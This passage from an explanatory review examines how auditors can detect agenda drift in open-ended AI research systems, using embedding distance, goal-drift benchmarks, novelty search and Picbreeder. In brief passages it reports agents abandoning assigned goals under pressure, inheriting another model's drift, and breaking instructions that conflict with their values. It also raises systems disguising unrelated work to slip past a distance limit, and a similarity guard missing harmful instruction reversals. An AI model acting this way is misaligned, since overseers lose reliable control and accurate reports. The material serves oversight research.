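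Rare niches need separate samples for the same reason. A random sample of 300 has a 54% chance of missing a niche of 20 entries. Even if all 20 were irrelevant, the overall result would barely change, but a small niche may be the start of a new direction. Auditors can read all 20 entries. In a niche of 200, they might read 20, but if they found no irrelevant entries, the upper limit on the niche's irrelevant share would still be about 13%. To estimate the irrelevant share of the whole archive, they have to weight each niche's result by its size, because small niches are over-represented in the combined sample.

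Sampling by niche also depends on the index. If a rare kind of work is hidden inside a large cluster, the auditor won't know to sample it separately. Extra samples of the newest entries, the most expensive ones and those farthest from the centre of their cluster can help find such work, but the auditor can't estimate how common it is from these samples alone.

The time an audit takes depends mainly on how closely the auditors read. Participants in the survey by Lu and colleagues had up to two minutes per task, so auditing 300 tasks at that pace would take ten hours at most. Expert reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues spent 32 minutes on each research idea, and at that pace the same audit would take 160 hours. Two minutes may be enough to compare a description with its instructions, but checking code and running it would usually take much longer.

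### What a readable archive leaves out

An auditor may learn little about the agents that the system has produced, even from an archive with accurate labels. In the archive of robot tasks, the description and code specify what the robot should do, but the robot's behaviour comes from a trained neural network. The auditor can read exactly what the reward was without learning how the network earns it or what the robot would do in a different setting.

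In 2020, Ecoffet and colleagues expected this problem to get worse if open-ended systems began designing new kinds of neural network from scratch, as evolution produced neurons and brains. Researchers had methods for interpreting networks, such as finding which neurons contributed to a decision or which inputs activate a particular neuron, but many of these methods required manual analysis and suited only particular network designs. Neuroscientists have worked for decades to understand just one design, the human brain. An open-ended search could produce many unfamiliar designs, and even a moderately complex one might take enormous effort to understand.

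Ecoffet and colleagues called for methods that could interpret new architectures automatically. They acknowledged that interpretability is too poorly defined to turn easily into a machine-learning problem. As a first step, they suggested applying existing methods to agents from current open-ended systems to find out where the methods fail and how to adapt them.

Self-improving coding agents store their changes as readable code, which makes them partly easier to inspect. But much of their behaviour comes from the language model the code calls, and the code changes don't explain how that model makes decisions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* warns that repeated self-modification could also make the agents' own logic increasingly complex and hard to interpret. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues add that such systems might change far faster than people can audit them.

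An auditor can often judge whether a finished theorem or program matters to people without understanding the agent that made it. Predicting what the agent will work on next is harder. Two agents could have equally useful archives, one because it pursues useful work and the other because it pursues high scores, which useful work has so far earned. Their records might look the same until the scoring changed.

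## Does distance from the starting goals reveal drift?

A computer can compare every artifact in an archive with the seed goals in minutes, while people can read or rate only a sample. The comparison usually measures semantic distance, which indicates how far the subject of the work has moved. It doesn't show whether people still value the work, because work at any distance from the goals can be valuable or worthless.

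### From texts to angles

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, usually a list of several hundred numbers. Developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The individual numbers aren't labeled, but each vector can be pictured as an arrow from a common starting point, and a small angle between two arrows suggests that the texts have similar meanings.

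Cosine similarity turns the angle into a number. For vectors a and b,

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |a| is the length of the arrow. Suppose a seed goal had the vector (1, 0) and a later task had (3, 4). Then a · b is 3 and the lengths are 1 and 5, so the similarity is 0.6. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, arrows at right angles 0, and opposite arrows −1.

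Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, convert this to a distance between 0 and 1:

semantic drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2.

A similarity of 0.6 gives a distance of 0.2. Unrelated texts tend to have arrows at roughly right angles, so the distance between them is about 0.5 rather than 1. A distance of 0.4 is therefore most of the way to the distance typical of unrelated texts.

### How SAHOO combines its measures

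In the experiments by Sahoo and colleagues, a language model repeatedly revised its answers to fixed tasks, and the team compared each new answer with the first one. Besides semantic drift, they measured the change in vocabulary. Let P_0 be the share of each word in the first answer, P_t its share in the later one, and M the average of the two. Then

lexical drift = ½ KL(P_0 ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_t ‖ M).

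KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one set of word frequencies predicts another. With base-2 logarithms, lexical drift is 0 if the two answers have identical word frequencies and 1 if they share no words. If half the words in the first answer were "graph" and half were "edge", and half the words in the later answer were "graph" and half were "network", the drift would be 0.5.

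A third measure tracks changes in layout, such as length and the use of lists, and a fourth tracks changes in the whole distribution of recent answers. The Goal Drift Index is a weighted average of the four, with weights of 0.38 for semantic drift, 0.12 for vocabulary, 0.21 for layout and 0.29 for distribution. Readings of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, would give an index of about 0.26.

The team fitted the weights to examples that people had labelled as drift or not. They then chose the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances missed drift against false alarms, and arrived at 0.44. The calibration used 18 tasks with three rounds of revision each, so only 54 observations lie behind these numbers. (*SAHOO* also gives the number of calibration tasks as six, and the share of test tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%, so its exact figures deserve caution.)

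The main test covered 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthful question-answering. The average index was between 0.32 and 0.36 in each area, well below the threshold. But the team does not report whether people judged that the answers had drifted, and it ran no comparison without the safeguards, so the low readings don't establish that the index detects drift. On the truthfulness tasks, the average index was 0.354 even though the model broke its constraints 170 times, including 91 fabrications. An embedding model can produce similar embeddings for an invented fact and a true one.

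Distance from a first answer can also rise because the answer has improved. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index provides little information if the starting point was bad, and that their framework works less well for open-ended tasks.

### From one text to an agenda

Researchers measure an agenda's semantic distance by embedding every artifact from a period and comparing the collection with the seed goals or with earlier work. They can measure the distance between the two collections' average vectors, or centroids. They can also average each artifact's distance to its nearest seed goal, or compare the distributions with the earth mover's distance, the least total movement that would turn one collection into the other.

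These methods can give different results. Suppose a system has two unrelated seed goals, A and B, and at first divides its work equally between them. The table shows the result each method would give after four possible changes, with distance always measured as in *SAHOO*.

| Later work (invented example) | Between centroids | To nearest seed goal | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still half on A and half on B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
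| All on a blend of A and B | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| All on A | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Half on A, half on an unrelated subject | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Comparing centroids misses the move to a blend, and the distance to the nearest seed goal misses the complete neglect of B. The earth mover's distance detects every change but has the same value whether B is dropped or replaced with something unrelated. Researchers therefore need more than one of these measures, and should weight artifacts by how much computing went into them.

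The choice of text also matters, because a paper may open with the seed goal and then contribute something quite different. *Drift Inspector* (Karimov, Ostarkov and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a language model to extract the separate claims of new contribution from each abstract before clustering them. Across six years of papers from EMNLP, a conference on language processing, the claims moved from classic tasks towards subjects such as reasoning and multimodality. This shift was less clear in counts based on whole abstracts. Human researchers made that move, so a large semantic shift alone does not show that research has become less relevant to people.

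### Early and late work

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, offer a method for separating scattered movement from a common trend. They studied posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and not research. For each agent with at least ten posts, they split the posts into an earlier and a later half and computed the centroid of each half. The agent's drift was

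D = 1 − cos(c_early, c_late),

which is twice the distance in *SAHOO*. They also subtracted the early centroid from the late one to get the direction of movement, d, averaged these directions across agents to get d̄, and calculated cos(d, d̄) for each agent. A value near 1 means that an agent moved the same way as the average.

Most agents moved only modestly, and their directions had almost nothing in common. They were as likely to move away from the centre of all posts as towards it. The site's daily centroids stayed almost fixed after the first few days, although individual posts remained very different.

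In a research archive, each niche could take the place of an agent. If most niches moved in a common direction, auditors could look for a shared cause, such as a change in the rule for keeping artifacts. To find out whether the movement was away from the seed goals, they would compare both centroids with the goals:

change in closeness = cos(c_late, seed goals) − cos(c_early, seed goals).

A negative value means that the niche has moved away.

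Small collections need a correction for chance. Each niche contributes to the average direction, so 25 niches that moved equally far in unrelated directions would still show an average agreement with it of 1/√25, or 0.2. Centroids of only a few artifacts also move more by chance, which may partly explain why the less active Moltbook agents seemed to drift more. Shuffling the artifacts' dates many times and repeating the calculation would show how much movement to expect if nothing had changed.

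In *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, Pal and Mueller (2026) come closest to doing this for real AI research. They mapped the first 103 papers from FARS, a system that ran for more than 417 hours in early 2026 and chose, carried out and wrote up its own studies. Later papers increasingly filled sparse parts of the map. Pal and Mueller interpret this as a mixture of established themes and new directions, but the map would look much the same if the system had been drifting. An automated reviewer gave the quality scores, so they don't show whether people cared about the new subjects.

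### Small steps that abandon the question

*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure in which an agent abandons its research question even though every step is reasonable. In the paper's example, an agent sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and gradually moves to benchmarks for prompt engineering. This is a position paper, and it proposes the failure rather than demonstrating it in an experiment.

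Comparing each round only with the previous one can miss gradual drift. *EvoSci* (2026) measures similarity between successive rounds of research ideas, which helps show whether a system is settling on a theme or changing direction. But if each round turned the agenda five degrees in the same direction, successive rounds would be only 0.002 apart. After 18 rounds, the agenda would be at right angles to the original question, at a distance of 0.5. *SAHOO* avoids this problem by always comparing with the starting point.

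Wang and colleagues likewise propose comparing every search query with the original question and flagging those below a chosen similarity. A second process would then check whether the evidence justified a new question or the agent had adjusted its question to match what it was already doing. This second check is essential because good researchers also change their questions. The similarity check could easily miss drift in their own example, because theoretical work on reasoning shares much of its vocabulary with prompt benchmarks.

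### What agents do and what they write

"Semantic drift" can refer to distance between embeddings, but *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for an agent's gradual departure from its objective. Other researchers call this departure goal drift and often measure it from actions.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. One version of the task was to minimise carbon emissions while messages from colleagues and clients pressed for profit. The score compares the share of the budget that the agent put into suitable stocks with its share in a run without pressure:

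goal drift = share without pressure − share with pressure,

or zero if the result is negative. An agent that invested 80% suitably without pressure and 60% with it would score 0.2. The team chose to measure purchases because models' accounts of their own goals may be unreliable. In other runs, the agent first had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to its main one. A second score recorded its failure to sell stocks that no longer fitted, and this drift through inaction was generally larger than drift through new purchases.

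The models in that study date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found almost no drift under the same pressure in newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when the newer models took over from an older one that had already drifted, many of them continued its drift. In runs where the goal changed partway through, most models recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks. A comparison of texts could have rated their stated plans as close to the new goal even though their portfolios were still far from it.

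This result may matter for open-ended systems because each round starts from an archive built by earlier rounds, and perhaps by weaker models. Menon and colleagues did not test such a system. They also tried a simulated emergency room, scored by the share of patient pairs in the wrong order, and found that the effect of inherited context depended heavily on the setting.

A model's preferences can also influence drift. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents were more likely to break instructions that conflicted with values such as security and privacy than instructions that supported those values.

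An agent can score well on keeping to its goal and still fail at the task. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, distinguishes abandoning a plan from following it but acting on the wrong object. An agent playing a puzzle game never abandoned its plan when it had an external store of commitments, but without the store it abandoned its plan on essentially every step the study could score. Even so, no agent completed a level in any of the study's 52 runs. The comparison comes from one game, with three runs per condition.

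Action-based scores also need a fixed goal and a way to tell which actions serve it. Researchers could calculate the share of an open-ended system's computing that goes to its seed goals, but people would have to decide which work serves those goals. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes existing goal-drift indices as early and non-standardised, and distinguishing drift from acceptable adaptation as an open problem.

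### When distance misleads

A system can describe the same problem in new words, as when a question about how many colours a map needs becomes one about vertices and edges. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) notes that word-based measures can overstate drift by flagging harmless paraphrases. Embeddings should help, but they also change with the wording.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a drift guard from a working agent system. The guard was supposed to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction changed its meaning, but it missed all 56 harmful changes. It was set to raise an alarm only when similarity fell below 0.60, and all 56 changes scored at least 0.83. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two instructions had a similarity of 0.9608, or a distance of about 0.02.

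Reversals of this kind matter less for tracking what the research is about, because a study that finds a drug harmful is just as relevant to patients as one that finds it safe. Reversals matter more if a seed goal includes a condition, such as a maximum cost or a safety requirement, that a small edit can remove. The guard was especially poor at detecting changes in quantities and changes from "must" to "should".

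The choice of embedding model can also change the answer. Frias tested nine configurations on pairs of texts matched for shared wording. The probability that a pair with the same meaning would score as more similar than a pair with opposite meanings ranged from 0.44 to 0.815, where chance is 0.5. At any of five thresholds taken from existing software, no configuration's accuracy, averaged over the two kinds of pair, exceeded 70%. The study used only 80 pairs, all labelled by one person, so the ranking of models may not hold elsewhere. Researchers tracking an archive should still test the embedding model on examples from their own field and check whether another model gives the same trend. If they replace the model during a run, they must re-embed the old artifacts, because vectors from different models are not comparable.

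Empty work can look relevant because it uses familiar vocabulary. Trivial variations on a seed theorem, for example, would all lie very close to it. Work can also stay on topic but get the priorities wrong. *ForeSci* (2026) describes a model that had to rank five research directions for the next six months. The model treated a lack of evaluation tools as a reason to postpone work on them, but the reference answer identified that lack as the main obstacle to progress. The model's reasoning was plausible and easy to trace to the evidence, and an embedding probably wouldn't place it far from the question.

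Even a perfect measure of distance in meaning would depend on which goals people wrote down at the start. If the goals mentioned only new malaria drugs, a better mosquito net would count as drift, though the people who wrote them presumably wanted fewer deaths from malaria. Broader goals would help here, but so much research is close to a goal such as "improve health" that measuring distance from it would rarely reveal drift.

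### Limiting the distance

Sheth and colleagues propose also using distance to control the search, by confining an open-ended system to a region within a distance ε of behaviour that people already know to be safe. The system would reject or penalise anything outside that region. Engineers might define the boundary formally in simple settings, while language models could estimate novelty and risk where the artifacts are texts. Sheth and colleagues also suggest limiting how much complexity or novelty can increase from one artifact to the next, with more freedom in art or games than in drug discovery. These are proposals for safety research that have not been backed by experiments.

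The same rule could apply to relevance, with seed goals in place of safe behaviour. A system would pursue an artifact x only if the distance from x to the nearest seed goal was at most ε. With ε = 0.2, the task in the first example would barely qualify.

Measuring distance lets researchers examine a remote artifact and decide to keep it, but a distance limit removes the artifact before anyone has judged it. This would exclude valuable work if such work often starts far from its eventual use. The limit also makes the measurement less informative, because an archive that excludes everything beyond 0.2 can never show an average distance above 0.2, however dull its contents become. A system may also learn to get around the limit by describing unrelated tasks in the language of the seed goals, as Goodhart's law would predict.

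Even if each step is limited, many small steps can still lead to an unrelated subject. The region can also move if developers keep adding newly approved artifacts to the set from which they measure ε. Keeping the original reference points fixed prevents this, but also prevents the system from following people's interests as they change.

Developers who impose a boundary can recover some of the lost information by recording the proposals it blocks. If the share of blocked proposals rose from 5% to 40%, the record would reveal a shift in what the system was proposing, even though the archive looked unchanged. People could then examine a sample of the blocked proposals to see whether the system was drifting or the boundary was too tight.

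## Do useful stepping stones look irrelevant at first?

A distance limit is costly only if valuable work often begins far from the seed goals. Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a 2015 book for general readers, argue that ambitious work usually does. Their argument has three premises:

1. An ambitious result needs stepping stones, which are intermediate steps that each bring something new within reach.
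2. The stepping stones seldom resemble the result.
3. A search guided by an objective keeps the candidates that most resemble the result and discards the others.

If all three are true, such a search will tend to discard the steps it needs.

The vacuum tube is a common example. *Review Essay* (kingcnut, 2026) recounts that engineers first used vacuum tubes to detect radio signals, and that ENIAC, the first general-purpose programmable computer, later needed more than 18,000 of them. Someone trying to build a computer in 1900 would have had little reason to start with radio receivers.

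Stanley and Lehman accept that modest goals, whose steps people can already see, are worth pursuing directly. Their earlier paper, *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, explains that the more ambitious the objective, the less people can learn from a rising score about how to reach it. They also argue that a search without an objective need not be aimless, since it can follow other information, such as what is new or interesting.

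### Deception

Researchers call a search problem deceptive when following the objective leads away from it. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) defines a deceptive problem more specifically as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm, guided by the objective, will not reach that objective in a reasonable time. An evolutionary algorithm repeatedly makes altered copies of its best candidates. The paper compares deception to a Chinese finger trap. Pulling the fingers apart is the obvious way to free them, but it achieves nothing. They come free only when pushed together, which seems to make matters worse.

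This definition classes a problem as deceptive when the search fails, so it doesn't establish how common deceptive problems are. Lehman and Stanley report that some researchers thought the field overemphasised deception, while another concluded that every challenging problem involves some deception. The premise that stepping stones seldom resemble the result therefore needs separate evidence.

### How an alien face became a car

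Much of the evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small neural network draws each picture. For every point, it takes the coordinates and the distance from the centre, and returns the brightness or colour. Users pick the pictures they like from a set of 15, and the program makes small random changes to their networks to produce the next set. Users can publish a picture for anyone to breed further. Almost all random networks draw blobs, but in seven years more than 1,000 users evolved nearly 10,000 pictures, including butterflies, skulls and planets.

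In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley describes how he came to breed a picture of a car. He started from an alien face that another user had published, hoping to breed more alien faces. After some rounds, the eyes had moved down and looked like wheels, and he soon had a recognisable car. He would never have chosen the face if he had been looking for a car. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), this surprise inspired him to design a search algorithm without an objective.

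Stanley reports that most of the site's best pictures have similar histories. The ancestors of its best-known skull looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. UCF (2015), a feature published by his university, quotes him saying that people made almost all the interesting discoveries without looking for them. Neither source gives a count, though one could be made from the site's records.

Some useful steps do look relevant. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models in place of people and compared two routes to a car. The human route went through a face, an eye and a frog. The AI route went through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament, so three of its four steps were already related to cars. These are only two lineages, but they show that the ancestors of a valuable result don't have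 to look unrelated to it.

### Trying to breed the same pictures on purpose

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what happens when a Picbreeder image becomes an explicit target. They used the site's own algorithm and type of network, but replaced the human user with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target's brightness and edges. They made 20 runs for each of six targets, each with 30,000 generations of 150 candidates.

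| Target | Generations when people found it | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The users whose choices led to the Skull saw 15 pictures per generation, or about 1,100 candidates along that line. Each automated run tested 4.5 million candidates and failed to reproduce it. Runs that succeeded in reproducing other pictures produced more complex networks than the originals. Networks for the Crescent averaged 20 functions, compared with seven in the original, because the search had matched the picture piece by piece.

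In a preliminary test that gave the search the correct network structure for the Simple target, 19 of 20 runs succeeded, which suggests that a poor scoring formula did not cause the failures. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate formula would make the problem worse, because the early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye and would be penalised more heavily.

The failure depends on the search method. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, reproduced the Skull almost exactly. Gradient descent calculates how each connection should change to reduce the error, while the evolutionary search tries random changes. A search can therefore reach a complicated target by increasing its resemblance to that target if it has the finished picture to copy, but researchers looking for an unknown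 drug or proof have no such picture.

The comparison also favours the original discoveries, because Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after people had found them. A site with thousands of lineages is likely to produce some striking pictures, even if each one is very improbable. Undirected breeding would probably not produce the same Skull twice, and Woolley and Stanley call it virtually impossible for a person to re-evolve it from scratch. They reply that Picbreeder's achievement is that it keeps producing interesting images, whichever they are. That is a sensible standard for an open-ended system, but the experiment then shows only that resemblance was a poor guide to these targets, not that a search without a target would have reached them more often.

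### Novelty search in a maze

Lehman and Stanley made that comparison with simulated robots in mazes. An evolutionary algorithm designed the neural network that steered each robot. One version rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. The other, novelty search, ignored the exit and rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. The novelty of robot x is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours among current robots and an archive of earlier ones:

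ρ(x) = [dist(x, μ_1) + … + dist(x, μ_k)] / k.

Here μ_1 is the most similar behaviour, μ_2 the next, and so on. A third version selected robots at random. The table shows how many runs found a robot that could reach the exit.

| Maze | Rewarding closeness | Rewarding novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 40 runs | 40 | 40 | 21 |
| Hard, 40 runs | 3 | 39 | 4 |
| Hard with two outer walls removed, 100 runs | 2 | 5 | – |

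In the medium maze, novelty search needed an average of 18,274 trials to reach the exit, while a search that rewarded closeness to the exit needed 56,334. The hard maze has dead ends near the exit, so a robot has to move away from the exit before it can reach it. There, rewarding closeness worked no better than chance. Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive, so these results show how badly an objective can mislead a search, but not how often this happens in real problems. Novelty search also did better on a task they had not designed around dead ends, which was to make two-legged robots walk as far as possible. Its best walkers covered 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 for those rewarded for distance.

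Lehman and Stanley also ran novelty search on a variation of the hard maze experiment that matters for relevance measures. They described each robot only by its distance from the exit, so two robots equally far away in opposite directions counted as the same. The search then succeeded in 11 of 40 runs instead of 39. When they recorded only which square of a four-by-four grid the robot ended in, the search still solved the maze consistently, though it took about three times as many trials. A rough record of each robot's position therefore preserved the stepping stones better than its exact distance from the exit.

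### Distance as a filter and as a record

These experiments are strong evidence against deleting or blocking artifacts for being far from the seed goals. If the goals describe an outcome, such as a cure for malaria, a distance limit works like the reward for finishing near the exit. If the goals are only starting tasks, like the alien face, the limit restricts the system to variations on what it started with.

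The argument against simply recording the distance is much weaker. The move from alien faces to cars was a real change of subject, and the owner of a research system would want to know about a similar one. The example shows only that such a change doesn't necessarily make the new work worthless. But recording can turn into filtering if managers cut a project's computing whenever its distance rises. The maze results also suggest keeping each artifact's full vector or niche along with the single distance, so that auditors can see which way the work has moved.

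It would be just as wrong to treat distance as a sign of promise. Suppose an archive holds 10,000 artifacts, half of them far from the seed goals, and 50 of the 10,000 will turn out to be stepping stones to something valuable. If 40 of those 50 are distant, then 80% of the stepping stones look irrelevant, and deleting the distant half would lose them. But only 0.8% of the 5,000 distant artifacts are stepping stones, and the rest are dead ends.

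Distance can't separate the 40 from the other 4,960, because an artifact is a stepping stone only if people or the system can later reach something useful from it. *The Emergence of Canalization and Evolvability in an Open-Ended, Interactive Evolutionary System* (2017), a study of Picbreeder, points out that nobody can list in advance the stepping stones to a picture that doesn't exist yet. The path to a picture of a house might pass through pictures of a fire hose, a teakettle and a school bus. Most differences lead nowhere, and the study identifies measuring which ones are interesting as the main challenge. Once a system has run for long enough, auditors can use its family tree to count how many of the older distant artifacts led to something people value. That gives a rough success rate for distant work in that system, though it will miss artifacts that become useful later.

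### Survivorship and circularity

The historical examples have a serious selection bias. Writers remember the vacuum tube because it led to the computer, but they leave out equally curious devices that led nowhere and inventions that came from people who pursued them directly. Without those cases, the examples show that unexpected stepping stones exist, but not that following curiosity succeeds more often than pursuing a goal. The experiments are better evidence because they count failures too, but they involve pictures and simulated robots.

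The Moon landings are the obvious counterexample, since NASA had an ambitious goal and reached it. kingcnut, drawing on the book, answers that engineers could by then break much of the work into known kinds of problem, which wasn't possible in 1865, when Jules Verne suggested firing people into space from a giant cannon. This distinction is fair, but it can make the argument circular. If a goal counts as ambitious only when nobody can see the steps to it, then every planned success becomes a modest goal after the fact. To avoid this, people would have to classify goals before they knew how the projects turned out.

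Published criticism of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* is mostly about its style. Atomic Object's *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”* calls it tedious, and the LessWrong review of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* finds it somewhat repetitive. A reader commenting on the LessWrong review makes the more substantial point that some goal-directed search methods, such as A*, use a better estimate of how much of the route remains, and that a good estimate may be more useful than novelty. A later maze experiment supports this. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, Woolley and Stanley (2013) rewarded robots for progress along the actual route to the exit instead of straight-line closeness. In the hard maze, this took an average of 26,954 trials, compared with 33,320 for novelty search. So an objective can work well if somebody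 already knows the route, but researchers are usually still trying to find it.

### When novelty loses its way

Lehman and Stanley warn against concluding that novelty search is better. In the maze without outer walls, it succeeded in only 5% of runs, because robots could always find somewhere new by driving off into empty space. Outer walls had contributed much to its success by limiting which new behaviours were possible. Hersh (2015), in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!*, nevertheless summarises the experiments as evidence that rewarding novelty is the best way to make progress towards a difficult goal.

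Novelty search can also continue long after it has solved the maze, by producing robots that stop in slightly different places. Lehman and Stanley admit that people would find these robots underwhelming, even if the networks controlling them were complex. This is a small example of agenda drift. One remedy is to reward novelty only among candidates that meet a minimum standard, much as organisms have to survive and reproduce. In mathematics, requiring only a checked proof would set the standard too low.

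Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, instead add a measure of quality, known as fitness. Their method calculates the effect of candidate x on a weaker candidate y as

e(x, y) = f(x) − f(y) − d(x, y),

where f is fitness and d is the distance between the two behaviours, multiplied by a weight. If e is zero or more, x dominates y, and the method ranks y lower. Suppose x has a fitness of 8 and y has 5. If they are 2 apart, e is 1 and x dominates y. If they are 4 apart, e is −1 and y is safe from x. A mediocre candidate can therefore survive if nothing better is nearby.

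The researchers tested this on an artificial problem that offers three directions at each stage. Two lead to moderately good solutions that the search can combine to reach the next stage, and the third leads to a better solution that is a dead end. The best solutions averaged 22.4 with behaviour domination, 6.5 with novelty alone and 2.6 with fitness alone. When the researchers stretched one dimension of the space a hundredfold, behaviour domination barely beat novelty (9.6 against 9.4), though a version that adjusted the weight automatically reached 15.7. In a simpler test with four peaks, novelty search was the fastest to find them all but was worse at keeping solutions near them.

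These averages come from only ten runs each, on problems built to contain useful stepping stones. The method also assumes that stepping stones are better than their neighbours, which may not be true of a half-formed idea. Still, the results are a good reason not to rely on novelty alone. They also suggest comparing artifacts with others of the same kind, so that a dull theorem in a crowded niche might be discarded but a mediocre one in a new field would be kept. Fitness would have to be measured by something like human ratings or tests of usefulness. Measuring it by closeness to the seed goals would bring back the original problem, an objection Woolley and Stanley make to hybrid methods in general.

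### People chose the stepping stones

Picbreeder had no overall objective, but it did not search for novelty alone, because a person chose the parents of every new generation. The crescent, doughnut and dish that led to the skull looked irrelevant to it, but each appealed to somebody at the time. Picbreeder therefore gives little support to the idea that work nobody finds interesting is likely to be valuable later.

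Users' tastes also varied: Earle and colleagues mention one prolific user who preferred basic shapes and straight lines, while others leaned towards insects or faces. A single enthusiast could keep a lineage going even if everybody else ignored it. Stanley and Lehman oppose seeking consensus because people disagree about which stepping stones are interesting. A drift study that reports only average ratings could miss an artifact that one rater in ten would eagerly pursue, so it should also report how many raters want the work continued.

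The rerun by Earle and colleagues shows how much the results can depend on who chooses the pictures. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro made the selections in 2,000 breeding sessions, repeated six times. On a measure of how varied the pictures looked, the human archive scored 0.681, the model's archives 0.614 and archives from random choices 0.612. The model's pictures were more recognisable than the random ones, but its archives often contained dozens of slight variations on the same form.

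The team then gave the model 1,000 different personalities. These archives scored 0.734 for how widely their pictures' captions differed in meaning, slightly above the human 0.730. But 10–20% of the pictures were uninterpretable patterns, mostly grey, and the team suspects that these had in effect fooled the models. An auditor relying on the caption score would have concluded that the system had matched people. The team had only one human archive for comparison and judged that archive's overall appeal informally, so a stronger model or a panel of independent judges might give a different result.

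### Human choices in the maze

In a 2013 experiment by Woolley and Stanley, people directed the search for a maze-solving robot. Six volunteers who knew about evolutionary algorithms each evolved five solutions to each maze. They saw 12 robots' paths at a time and selected the promising ones. They then asked the program for ordinary offspring, a short novelty search starting from their selections, or direct optimisation towards the exit. The table shows the number of robots tried before one reached the exit, averaged over 30 runs.

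| Method | Medium maze | Hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Human selection with novelty search | 6,729 | 7,481 |
| Novelty search alone | 22,116 | 33,320 |
| Reward for following the actual route | 22,594 | 26,954 |
| Reward for closeness to the exit | 55,066 | only 4 of 30 runs succeeded |

The volunteers made only about 30 choices per run. They solved the hard maze in under seven minutes on average, including thinking time, which was 3.5 times faster than novelty search alone. Human judgement was a much better guide here than distance from the goal.

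However, the volunteers had the advantage of seeing the whole maze. Woolley and Stanley included the reward for following the actual route to test whether this explained the result, and people still did far better. They argue that people also noticed signs that are hard to put into a formula, such as a needless loop in a robot's path. But the volunteers knew what the robot had to do, and 12% of their choices in the hard maze and 22% in the medium one were requests to optimise directly for the exit. The experiment therefore tested informed judgement about a known goal rather than curiosity about where a search might lead.

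The experiment also doesn't show whether human judgement would still help when people can't follow the work. Woolley and Stanley expect the benefit to carry over to other tasks, such as walking, where a person can see that a swinging leg is promising even if the robot falls over, but they acknowledge that only further experiments can settle this. A simple test would be to hide the walls from some volunteers and see how much of their advantage remained.

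The volunteers judged paths and Picbreeder's users judged pictures, which anyone can take in at a glance, so they didn't need to understand the neural networks they were breeding. People might similarly judge a program by what it does without reading its code. A theorem in an unfamiliar field offers nothing so easy to look at, and Si, Hashimoto and Yang found that even experts judged research ideas poorly before anyone had carried them out. If people can't see what an artifact does or where it might lead, their interest may be no better a guide than distance.

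## Do human-designed tests show that self-generated tasks stay useful?

People can also check for drift without judging each task a system invents. They write their own tasks, keep them out of the system's training and task generation, and test the system on them at regular intervals. If practice on the tasks it invents keeps improving its results on these held-out tasks, the system is still learning something people want it to know from that practice.

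For a fair comparison, researchers save a copy of the system after, say, every 1,000 tasks and test all the copies with the same tools and number of attempts. A rising score suggests that the recent tasks were useful, although further practice on older ones could have the same effect. A flat score is harder to interpret because the new tasks may teach nothing relevant, the system may have reached its capacity, or the tests may be too easy or too hard to show improvement. If scores fall, the new tasks may be replacing more valuable practice or teaching the system wrong answers.

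### Mazes and obstacle courses

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, tested agents this way. In unsupervised environment design, developers leave some features of a simulated world open, such as where the walls go, and a program sets them to suit the agent in training. Their method, PAIRED, has a designer that builds mazes and two agents that try to solve them. The designer's reward is

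regret = score of the second agent − score of the first agent.

The designer gets no reward for an impossible maze, because both agents fail. It gets the most reward for mazes that only the second agent can solve, so it has to build harder ones as the first agent improves.

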